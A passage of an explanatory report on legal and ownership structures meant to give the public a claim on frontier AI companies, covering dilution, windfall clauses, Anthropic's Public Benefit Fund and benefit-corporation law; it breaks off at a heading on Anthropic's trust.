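# Ownership structures that keep a public claim on AI companies as they grow: windfall clauses, benefit trusts, public shares and golden shares

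## Claims on a company and how growth changes them

A public claim on a company is a legal right that the public has, directly or through someone acting for it, to part of the company's profits or a say in its decisions. Researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed such claims on the few private firms that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. These proposals most often concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

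A windfall clause commits a company to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. Anthropic lets an independent trust choose most of its directors. Other schemes would put shares in a public fund, or give a government a golden share, which carries a veto over specified decisions but little or no claim on profits. Critics of all these schemes think that taxes, regulation or publicly built AI would work better.

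The ownership schemes all rest on ordinary company law. A right that looks large when a company grants it may be small once the company has raised a hundred billion dollars from other people, so this report covers the law and the arithmetic before the schemes themselves.

### Shares, directors and the charter

A share is a bundle of rights in a company. Cash-flow rights entitle the owner to part of the profits, any dividend (a payout to shareholders) and the price if someone buys the company. Control rights let the owner vote, choose directors or block decisions. In the simplest company, someone who owns a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes.

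Shareholders do not run the company, though. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. Shareholders act mainly by electing the board and, normally, by removing directors if a majority wishes. (Delaware is the American state where Anthropic and many other large companies have their legal home.)

A company's founding document is its charter, which American lawyers call the certificate of incorporation. It sets how many shares the company may issue and divides them into share classes, each with its own cash-flow and control rights. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets drafters choose these rights almost freely. A class may have full, limited or no voting rights. It may receive dividends before other classes, or convert into a different class later. Its rights may also depend on outside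 events, as long as the charter clearly states how, so a lawyer could write a class that receives nothing until annual profits pass a very high threshold. The charter can also let one class elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

A company can therefore separate control from economic rights completely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes one class of shares that elects a majority of the directors but has no economic rights, and another that has full economic rights but no general vote.

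### How companies raise money

A young company usually raises money in private rounds, selling new shares to a small group of investors. The board sets the price, and Delaware law treats the directors' judgment of the value of what the company receives as conclusive unless there is actual fraud. Existing shareholders often have no vote on a round unless the company has run out of authorised shares or their class has a veto.

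The share of the company that new investors get depends on the valuation. A "pre-money" valuation excludes the new cash and a "post-money" valuation includes it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a $122 billion round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026), so the new investors got about 14% of the company. By mid-November it had reportedly raised another $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, a figure that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* took from CNBC, which would give those investors only 1.2%.

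Some investors instead lend through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a later event such as a listing. The company gets cash without settling what a share is worth today, and the other owners find out only later how much of the company they have given up. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic came from notes that converted at the listing. Such notes can also distort the accounts, because a rise in the share price increases the value of what the company owes noteholders, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes a paper loss of about $80 billion to this effect.

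A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets the general public buy shares in a company. The company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, and publishes a prospectus stating the number of shares and a price range. It may sell the shares only once the registration takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, reporting for Bloomberg, put the total at $107.3 billion: the company sold 956.4 million shares at $83, its co-founders sold 23.6 million of their own, and a group of companies including Google and Microsoft bought $26 billion of stock privately. The valuation was roughly $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", counting the shares that options and similar promises will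 later create. The co-founders' sale created no new shares. The newly issued shares came to about 7% of the company, before the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy.

Besides shares, investors in private rounds usually ask for a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, the right to join later rounds, and a liquidation preference, which returns their money first if someone buys the company or it closes. Spark Capital, one of Anthropic's venture backers, has a board seat. A liquidation preference can reduce what other owners receive even if their percentage stays the same. Suppose investors put $200 million into a company for 40% of it, with a preference, and a buyer then pays $250 million for the whole company. The investors take back their $200 million and the other owners divide the remaining $50 million. A public fund with 10% of the shares gets about $8 million,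 instead of the $25 million it would get without the preference. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company lists, so this risk applies mostly while the company is private.

Large suppliers can bargain by contract instead. Those that finance Anthropic have contracts that set when it can draw the money and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner points out that this does not show that any of them has used those terms as pressure.

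### Dilution: a worked example

Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when the company issues new shares to others. Suppose a public fund owns 10% of a company, or 100,000 of its 1,000,000 shares. The company then raises money five times, each time issuing new shares equal to 15% of the enlarged company. In the first round it issues about 176,500 shares, which is 15% of the new total of 1,176,500. The fund still has its 100,000 shares, and they now make up 8.5%. Every further round multiplies the percentage by 0.85 again:

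10% × 0.85⁵ ≈ 4.4%

The holding falls to 7.2%, 6.1% and then 5.2% on the way to its final level. The fund loses more than half of its percentage stake without selling any shares.

The fund has not necessarily lost money. If the new investors pay a fair price, their cash offsets the new shares and each old share keeps its value. After five such rounds, the fund breaks even if the company is worth about 2.25 times its starting value. If the company has grown from $10 billion to $200 billion, the fund's stake has grown from $1 billion to almost $8.9 billion. OpenAI's two rounds of 2026 show the same effect on a smaller scale. A 1% stake just after the March round was worth $8.5 billion on paper. After the November round, that stake was slightly less than 1% and worth about $12.4 billion, ignoring shares issued to staff and others in between.

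A higher share price doesn't make up for diluted votes, because a holder with 4.4% of the votes is outvoted on the same motions at any price. Dilution also matters for a cash-flow right if its purpose is to secure a set share of AI profits for the public rather than a good return on a stake. The 10% that politicians announced would have shrunk to 4.4% by the time the profits arrived.

The term "anti-dilution right" covers several different arrangements. A pre-emptive right lets the owner buy a proportionate part of every new issue. Delaware shareholders have this right only if the charter or a contract grants it, and it is expensive to use. Keeping a 10% stake at 10% through a round like OpenAI's in March would have cost $12.2 billion. Venture investors more often get a right to extra shares if the company later sells stock for less than they paid, which has no effect if the price only rises.

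A stake is truly non-dilutable only if the company has a duty to give the holder free shares in every round. Those shares reduce the other owners' stakes. In the worked example, the public fund keeps 5.6 percentage points that it would otherwise have lost. About 3.8 of them come from the other original owners and 1.8 from the investors in the first four rounds.

Protecting voting control from dilution costs other shareholders less than protecting a claim on profits, because it doesn't reduce their dividends. A fixed-vote share carries a set percentage of the votes however many other shares exist. Anthropic's founders jointly hold one with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, and new share issues will not dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

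A claim can also begin as a warrant, a right to receive or buy shares later on terms fixed now. Delaware law lets a board issue warrants with or without a sale of shares, and with or without a time limit. A warrant to buy a million Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 would have been worth at least $14 million at the end of the first day's trading, when the shares closed at $97.17 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). A warrant ordinarily carries no votes or dividends until the holder uses it, which suits a government that wants part of the gains without a role in management. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests warrants or small non-voting stakes in AI firms that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or energy support. A warrant over a fixed number of shares is diluted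 in each funding round, just as shares are, while one over a fixed percentage of the company keeps that percentage until it is used.

### Amendment and non-enforcement

Dilution can weaken a claim while leaving the right itself intact. A claim can also weaken because the owners amend the charter or because nobody enforces it.

Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board proposes a charter amendment and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. A class of shares votes separately, even if it normally has no vote, when the amendment would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights. The charter may also require a larger majority for some action, such as two-thirds, and repealing that requirement then takes the same two-thirds vote. A public claim written as a special right of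 its own share class is therefore fairly well protected, while a promise in a mission statement has none of these protections.

The class vote covers fewer changes than its name suggests. In 2022 Fox and Snap amended their charters so that officers would no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care, the duty to make decisions with proper diligence. The Delaware Supreme Court decided that holders of non-voting shares were not entitled to a separate vote on the change, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) recounts. In the opinion, published by Delaware Courts, the judges ruled that the ability to sue was not a power, preference or special right of the class. The statute's list of triggers also omits the creation of a new class that ranks ahead of the old one, so anyone drafting a public claim would do well to include an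 express veto over new senior classes.

Supermajority locks can also have gaps. Fioravanti, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, heard a dispute over a company whose charter required two-thirds of the votes for amendments. The board wanted to convert the company into a Nevada corporation, which Delaware law allows with a simple majority, and the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. A careful drafter would explicitly include mergers, conversions and moves to another state in the lock.

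Non-enforcement is harder to detect than dilution or amendment. Anyone with the list of shareholders can calculate dilution, and an amendment is a filed document, but a holder can decline to use a right without leaving any such record. An investor with billions at stake has a strong reason to watch the company and sue. Members of the public usually cannot sue over a right that a trustee or an official holds for them, and that trustee or official may gain nothing personally by challenging the company. The Fox and Snap ruling is also relevant, because a holder who cannot recover damages from careless officers has less reason to go to court.

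### Why frontier AI raises the question now

The largest laboratories need huge sums. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing, then raised that to $856 billion in a July presentation that projected a cash burn of $278 billion. In the third quarter OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic is nearer to breaking even. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and October revenue equivalent to $81 billion a year. But Anthropic has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Goldman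 Sachs analysts expect no positive annual free cash flow (cash left after investment) before 2030.

More fund-raising is likely, though each round may add less than 15% in new shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, new shares equal to 15% of the company would raise $225 billion. The worked example therefore fits a company's early years better than its trillion-dollar ones. For a claim created once the company is that large, amendment and non-enforcement may be greater risks than dilution.

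The other reason is that if AI profits do grow to fit the valuations, most of the gain will go to people who already own the shares. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites Reuters estimates that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has a stake worth close to $20 billion, or some $140 billion between them, and that ICONIQ Capital, an early investor, has one worth around $30 billion. Another estimate in the same report is that 598 employees have at least $100 million each. These are paper values. The shares fell to $88.91 on their second day, and many investors worry about a bubble. If they are right, a public claim would bring in little.

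### The mechanisms side by side

A profit cap limits how much investors can receive and sends any excess to another party. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. An industrial foundation is a self-governing charitable foundation with a controlling stake in a business. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for a country's citizens or treasury.

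| Mechanism | Who holds the right | Money | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A recipient that the company names, such as a charity | Yes, once profits pass a threshold | No |
| Profit cap | The party that receives the excess | Yes, above the cap | Not by itself |
| Public benefit corporation | No separate holder | No | Weak: a duty on directors |
| Trust that elects directors | Independent trustees | No | Yes |
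| Industrial foundation | The foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Public shareholding | A sovereign wealth fund or state agency | Yes | Only if the shares have votes |
| Warrant | A government or public fund | Later, if the shares gain value | None before use |
| Golden share | Usually a state | Little or none | Yes: a veto over listed decisions |

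## Binding a company in advance to share extreme profits

A company is most willing to promise part of a fortune before anyone knows who will make it. Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance of earning a trillion dollars a year. Promising to share that money costs each of them, on average, a hundredth of what it would cost the eventual winner. They can also discuss fair terms calmly, because none expects to be the one that pays. Once a company has won, the promise costs it the full amount, and it can afford the best lawyers and lobbyists to argue against making one.

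The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version of this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested that a company could pay its shareholders as usual up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars of profit a year, and share anything above it with all of humanity. Hardly any company expects to reach such a ceiling, so he thought the promise would cost almost nothing.

Six years later O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the suggestion into a contract with a schedule of payments. They worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom then directed. They worried about a future in which AI systems do most of the work and the shareholders of a few firms receive most of the income. They wrote that they were not very confident that companies ought to adopt the clause.

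### The 2020 schedule

The company first adds up the annual profit of its whole group before income tax, so that it cannot hide money in a subsidiary. It then divides the total by gross world product, the combined output of all countries, using an estimate from an agreed body such as the World Bank. A fixed dollar threshold would be simpler, but it could stop identifying extreme profits if AI made the world economy grow much faster than it does now.

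The last step works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band. The dollar figures in the right-hand column are based on current world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this band | The band in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
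| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

A company that made $2 trillion in profit in a year would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion). The total would be about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit. A company that made $200 billion would owe only $800 million.

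The total owed rises smoothly with profits, so a company always keeps more by earning more and has no reason to hold its profits below a threshold. The 1% band is mainly for practice. O'Keefe and colleagues note that large American companies already give away about that share of their profits. Small early payments would let the recipients set up their procedures while little money is at stake, and would make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.

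These thresholds are very high. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, reached the 1% rate. The team found no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate. Anthropic is far below both. KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) puts its adjusted operating income for the first half of 2026 at $1.6 billion, and it made an operating loss in the third quarter. Even if it kept up its first-half pace for a full year, it would have to earn nearly 40 times as much before it owed anything, and about 375 times as much to reach the 20% rate.

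If investors value a company at 20 times its yearly pre-tax profit, the company would owe its first payment under the clause once it was worth about $2.4 trillion, and the 20% rate would start at about $24 trillion. Anthropic could earn enough to justify its $1.5 trillion valuation and still owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause covers only extreme profits that are unlikely to occur, and would leave ordinary success to other measures.

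They also offered the schedule as an illustration and listed ways to change it. A company could pay in shares instead of cash. The trigger could be its market value, the total price of its shares, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders, but a company might then have to pay in a year without profits. Another variant is a profit cap, which OpenAI adopted in 2019.

### Who would receive the money, and how the contract would bind

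The company would sign its contract with a "distributor", an organisation that spends the money or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors to do as much good as possible per dollar and to resist capture by powerful people. Two people might have to approve each payment, for example, and managers might have to publish their reasons for large decisions. Because the clause is meant to benefit everyone, the public might also elect some of the decision-makers, or individuals might have the right to sue over mismanagement.

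Companies are unlikely to sign unless they also get some influence over how the money is spent, which is in tension with the other aims. The proposal's default is to distribute the money worldwide, but it leaves the split open. Each country or each person could receive an equal share, or the poorest could receive more or be paid sooner.

Shareholders could vote to remove a right the distributor held under the company's charter, but they cannot vote away a debt the company owes it under a contract. The company and the distributor can still change the contract by agreement, so a distributor that had grown close to the company could quietly release it from the debt. How well the contract works therefore depends largely on who appoints the people who run the distributor, and on whether anyone else can enforce the contract if they don't.

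### Whether American law allows the promise

O'Keefe and colleagues argue, mainly from Delaware law, that a company can lawfully promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though its directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders.

Delaware lets every corporation make charitable gifts. Directors must use that power in the company's interests, but courts review their decisions under the business judgment rule, deferring to honest and properly informed decisions by directors with no personal stake. The benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill. Delaware courts also require a gift to be "reasonable", using the federal limit on corporate tax deductions for charity, 10% of taxable income in a year, as a rough guide.

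The main precedent is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, in which shareholders challenged a company's donations to a museum. The two sides disagreed over whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The Court of Chancery approved a settlement that included the gift, calling it within the range of reasonableness, but never decided which figure was right. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision. The team also reports that no American court has struck down a corporate gift in a modern case.

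On the 2020 schedule, a company would pass the 10% guide once its profits reached about 1.9% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues argue in response that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in 2010 dollars. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year for ever. Discounting those payments for the delay and multiplying by 1% gives an expected cost of $649 million. By comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million in the same dollars.

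That figure is somewhat low because the formula multiplies a payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, which amounts to a discount rate of about 11%, not the 10% given in the text. At 10%, the cost is about $1.08 billion, or two and a half times Gilead's giving instead of one and a half times. The promise still looks affordable for a large company.

They support the argument with an analogy to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. A guaranteed payment of that size would have been hard to defend as a salary, but the options were reasonable pay because they were worth little when the board granted them.

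The analogy with stock options supports judging a promise as of the time the board makes it, but it is less useful for deciding whether the company gets anything in return. An executive with options has a reason to raise the share price, and the options pay out only if shareholders have gained too. A charity that may receive money in 2060 does no work for the company in the meantime, so any benefit to the company must come from goodwill among staff, customers and governments. *Sullivan* is also a narrow precedent, because the court was approving a settlement over a gift of limited size and had no reason to consider an open-ended promise.

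The assumed 1% chance matters even more. A leading company today might have a 10% chance of earning $2 trillion a year starting in ten years. If it did earn that much, it would owe $171 billion a year under the schedule. At a 10% discount rate, the promise would cost about $72 billion in present value, and a board would struggle to show that the goodwill gained was worth that much. The legal argument is therefore strong for a young laboratory with poor odds but weak for a company that investors already expect to succeed.

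A manager who works for the charity that receives the money would probably lose the protection of the business judgment rule, although courts have tolerated gifts to charities on whose boards managers merely sit. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic should have an easier case than the ordinary companies O'Keefe and colleagues analysed, because its directors have a duty to a public purpose. They also looked briefly at China, whose company law includes an aspirational provision that firms bear social responsibilities, but none of them was an expert in Chinese law.

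### Would a clause slow a race between companies?

A promise to share extreme profits might change how companies behave before any of them earns such profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines this using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. It models firms competing to build AI powerful enough to transform society, where competition pushes them to release systems before the systems are safe. It then adds a windfall clause to study when firms would join and whether their promises would be credible. The modelled firms benefited from joining in a wide range of situations and joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals were.

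It may seem odd that a firm could gain by promising money away. A much simpler case than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how it can happen. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance. A firm that cuts corners on safety raises its own chance by ten percentage points at its rival's expense. But each firm that does so also causes expected losses of 8 to both of them, through accidents or public anger. Cutting corners gains a firm 10 and costs it 8, so both do it. Their chances are even again, and each now expects:

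50 − 8 − 8 = 34

If both firms promise to give away a quarter of the prize, a firm that cuts corners gains only 7.5 and still loses 8, so both are careful and each expects 37.5. If carelessness caused losses of only 5, the firms would have to give away more than half of the prize to remove the incentive to cut corners. Each would then expect less than 25, compared with 40 without a clause, so neither would sign. As in the fuller model, firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

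The result in this example depends on two conditions. First, both firms must sign. A firm that signs alone expects 22 while its careless rival expects 52, so a sensible contract would take effect only when the rival joins. Second, a firm must stand to lose something in a disaster besides its chance of winning. Otherwise, the clause reduces the gains and the losses from racing in the same proportion, and the firm behaves as before.

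The results of Bova and colleagues are about modelled firms and may not apply to the 2020 schedule, because real companies are competing now for customers, staff and investment at profit levels where the schedule's rate is zero or, for the most profitable technology groups, 1%. Such a clause could slow them only if the distant prospect of a trillion-dollar profit is a large part of what motivates them.

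### Evasion, enforcement and refusal

With enough money at stake, a company will look for a way out of its promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider several. Moving profits to a subsidiary doesn't help, because the calculation includes profits from the whole group. Paying everything to shareholders as dividends first is illegal, because a binding clause creates a debt and companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their debts.

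Selling the technology to a company that has not signed the clause is harder to rule out. The clause's proponents reply that the sale price also counts as profit. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and shareholders would keep $1 trillion of that after the clause. A buyer could offer $2 trillion, more than shareholders would otherwise keep, but the company would owe the distributor a share of that price too. Shareholders gain from a sale only if the price exceeds what the technology is worth to the company that already has it.

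This works for assets that a company can sell, but less well for people. The researchers who might produce a windfall can leave a company that has signed and start one that has not, and no contract with the old company will cover the new one's profits. Anthropic, for example, began in 2021 as a group of researchers who had left OpenAI, according to KBBI. OpenAI's profit cap did not apply to the new company.

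A clause triggered by profit can also miss gains in a company's value. A company that puts its revenue into computing and salaries can report little profit for years while its shares become extremely valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that a badly designed schedule might encourage wasteful investment, and their smooth rates reduce that incentive. But AI companies also have legitimate reasons to spend almost everything they earn. A trigger based on market value would register the gain much earlier.

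The team worries more about enforcement than evasion. A company that owes money under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might outspend the distributor in court or bribe officials. They suggest writing the contract under a legal system with strong courts, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They accept that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. They also argue that a clause would steady society, quoting Bostrom and two colleagues on how existing agreements might fray during very rapid technological change. But the clause would itself be one of those agreements, so it might fray too.

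Investors may prefer a rival that hasn't promised to share its profits. The proposed answer is to pay the distributor in non-voting shares, or in bonds that turn into shares after a windfall, and let the company sell new preferred shares that rank ahead of them. That should reassure new investors, but it does so by ranking the public's claim below theirs. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a clause would do little damage to innovation, because extreme profits are so unlikely that they account for only a small part of investors' expected returns.

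Companies might refuse to sign. Proponents of a windfall clause reply that a company with trillion-dollar profits would face heavy taxes or seizure anyway if millions of people were unemployed, so it would do better to get credit for volunteering. It would also get that credit when it signed, decades before any payment. As evidence that a good reputation benefits a company, they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. The study is limited evidence, because the firms may differ in many other ways.

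A more serious problem, which *The Windfall Clause* mentions only in passing, is that managers have to look after shareholders, so a company should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to earn a windfall. The companies that sign will therefore tend to be the ones that never have to pay. The paper recommends that companies sign soon, because leaders of the field had already endorsed shared prosperity in principle and might feel differently when a fortune was in sight. That was good advice in 2020, but it is much harder to follow now that investors have valued several AI companies at close to a trillion dollars or more.

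### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has adopted a scheme that resembles two of the 2020 variants, payment in shares and a trigger based on market value. On 18 October 2026, a month before it listed, it announced it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic and would receive another 2% of the shares, at the board's discretion, for each 50% rise in the company's value. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the commitment needed stockholders' approval.

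The fund now holds nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic has mentioned large gifts to non-profits and payments to particular groups of people as possible uses. It had already committed $200 million to studying AI's effect on workers, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* quotes it as saying that "bolder approaches may be needed". It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead.

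His objection has some legal force. A company that moves 5% of its shares into a wholly owned subsidiary has not yet given anything away. Any dividend on those shares stays within the same corporate group, and Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. The public receives something when the fund gives away shares or money, and no outsider has a right to either before then. The 2020 design would have created an outside creditor from the first day.

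The sole owner of a limited liability company can normally rewrite its rules or close it, unless the founding agreement prevents that. Anthropic said in October that it would publish details of the fund's governance in the following months, and those details will matter more than the percentage. The fund would become a public claim if an independent manager could veto its closure or an outside charity had a right to the shares. Otherwise, its main protection is Anthropic's board, where an independent trust elects most of the members. A stockholder vote would be a weaker safeguard, because the founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote.

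#### How the fund could grow

Anthropic set the first threshold at a rise of more than 50% from the offer price of $83, or about $124.50 a share. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether each further 50% rise is calculated from the previous threshold or from the original offer price.

| Fund's stake if the board approves every increase | Share price, measured from the last threshold | Share price, measured from the offer price |
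|---|---|---|
| 7% | $124.50 | $124.50 |
| 9% | $186.75 | $166.00 |
| 11% | $280.13 | $207.50 |
| 13% | $420.19 | $249.00 |

The gap between the two rules widens quickly as the share price rises. At $560 a share, the fund would have 13% of the company under the first rule and 27% under the second. The second rule would give it the entire company once the shares reached 25 times the offer price. No board can have intended that without a cap, so the first rule is more likely. These percentages ignore dilution.

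Under either rule the board may decline to add the shares, so the later increases are closer to a published plan than to a commitment. The company has already carried out its commitment to the opening 5%.

#### The founders' and employees' pledges

The fund is the smaller part of what Anthropic presents as its contribution to the public. The company counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to public purposes, a total that includes the founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations.

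Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven Anthropic co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes then estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion. The Straits Times describes the pledge as 80% of their equity, which would exclude any other assets they own. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires, with the Founders Pledge, which binds entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Unless Anthropic's founders have signed a binding contract like the Founders Pledge, no charity could force them to donate.

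The company's commitment is firmer under the matching programme. About half of the employees take part. Anthropic gives three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every one from newer staff. UA.News reports that the company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could reach $53 billion. However, Anthropic matches only the shares that employees actually donate. Some of the shares may also go into donor-advised funds, which can hold the money before giving it to charities.

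If 850 million shares are 5% of the company, the 550 million set aside for matching are a little over 3%. So the company itself is responsible for about 8 of the 20 percentage points, and the other 12 depend on what the founders and employees do with their own shares. The recipients will also differ, because donors choose their own causes. Interviews by TechCrunch suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation.

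#### The fund and the 2020 design compared

| Feature | 2020 windfall clause | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profits above 0.1% of world output | None for the first 5%; then rises in Anthropic's value |
| What the company gives | Cash each year, in the main version | Shares |
| Rate | 1%, 20%, then 50% of profit in each band | 5% of shares, plus 2% at each threshold |
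| Duty to pay | Yes, under a contract | The first 5% is in place; the board decides on the rest |
| Who holds the money | An outside distributor | A company that Anthropic owns |
| Who can enforce it | The distributor, in court | No outside party, on the terms announced in October |
| Who benefits | People worldwide, by default | Causes or groups that the fund selects |
| The public's say | No votes in the company; possibly elections for some of those who distribute the money | No votes in the company, and none announced in the fund |
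| Competitors | Any company may sign | Anthropic only |

The fund does much better on timing. It already has tens of billions of dollars of shares, while a windfall clause would have produced nothing from Anthropic so far and might never produce anything.

The fund's claim could also be larger in the extreme case that the clause was written for. Suppose Anthropic one day earns $2 trillion a year and investors value it at $40 trillion, about 27 times its value at the listing. If each threshold builds on the last, the company will have passed eight of them, and the fund's stake could be 21%. Before any dilution, 21% of the profits would be $420 billion a year, compared with $171 billion under the 2020 schedule. But 16 of the 21 percentage points would come from decisions that the board was free to make differently, and a future board would make the later ones when each 2% was worth hundreds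 of billions of dollars.

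## Benefit corporations and trusts that choose directors

Anthropic's board will decide how much the Public Benefit Fund grows, and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of that board. The idea is that the public's claim should be a say in decisions, held inside the company by trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in it.

When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that people who might suffer from a dangerous AI system usually have no contract with its maker, so they cannot bargain over price and terms as customers, workers and suppliers can. Directors answer to shareholders and often receive part of their pay in shares. Anthropic also argued that laws had not yet caught up with AI and that it should adjust its own governance in the meantime. It described the result as "a different kind of stockholder", one that chooses directors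 but has no financial interest in dividends.

A claim of this kind can work earlier than a claim on profits, because a board can delay a dangerous product before anyone is hurt, while a public fund can only spend money afterwards. Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme situations and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. For example, they could make sure that managers have a reason to test new models for catastrophic risks even when a rival might release first.

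### What the law asks of a benefit corporation

The trust is paired with a public benefit corporation, a legal form that many smaller companies also use. The Delaware Code's subchapter on these companies sets out the directors' balancing duty and leaves each company to state its public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

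Suppose a board learns that holding back a model for three months would cost $5 billion and reduce the risk of a serious accident by an uncertain amount. The directors of an ordinary company could choose the delay, but they would have to defend it as good for the company, perhaps because an accident would bring lawsuits. The directors of a benefit corporation could choose it because they judged the lower risk to the public to be worth $5 billion.

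The directors could also release the model on time. Under the statute, directors have done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Either choice would pass that test, so the law protects a board that wants to put the public first but does little to make other boards do so.

At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on the public benefit. The statement must cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts relevant to those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

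Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made the duty much easier to enforce. At the listing valuation, 2% would have been about $30 billion of stock, while the $2 million threshold came to about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which a wealthy campaigner or a few hundred small investors could buy.

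Members of the public who own no shares cannot sue directors for striking the wrong balance between competing interests. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they would benefit from the company's public purpose or are affected by its conduct. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue under the ordinary law on accidents or defective products.

Shareholders may also have little incentive to enforce a public purpose, since winning could cost them money. Some might instead sue the board for giving up too much profit. Damages are unlikely in either kind of suit. An honest failure to balance profit and public purpose properly does not by default count as bad faith, so a charter that shields directors from damages for careless decisions will normally cover it too.

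Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the benefit corporation form allowed its directors to consider the public but did not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to act in the public's interests. It intended the trust to provide both the accountability and the incentive.

### The trust as designed in 2023

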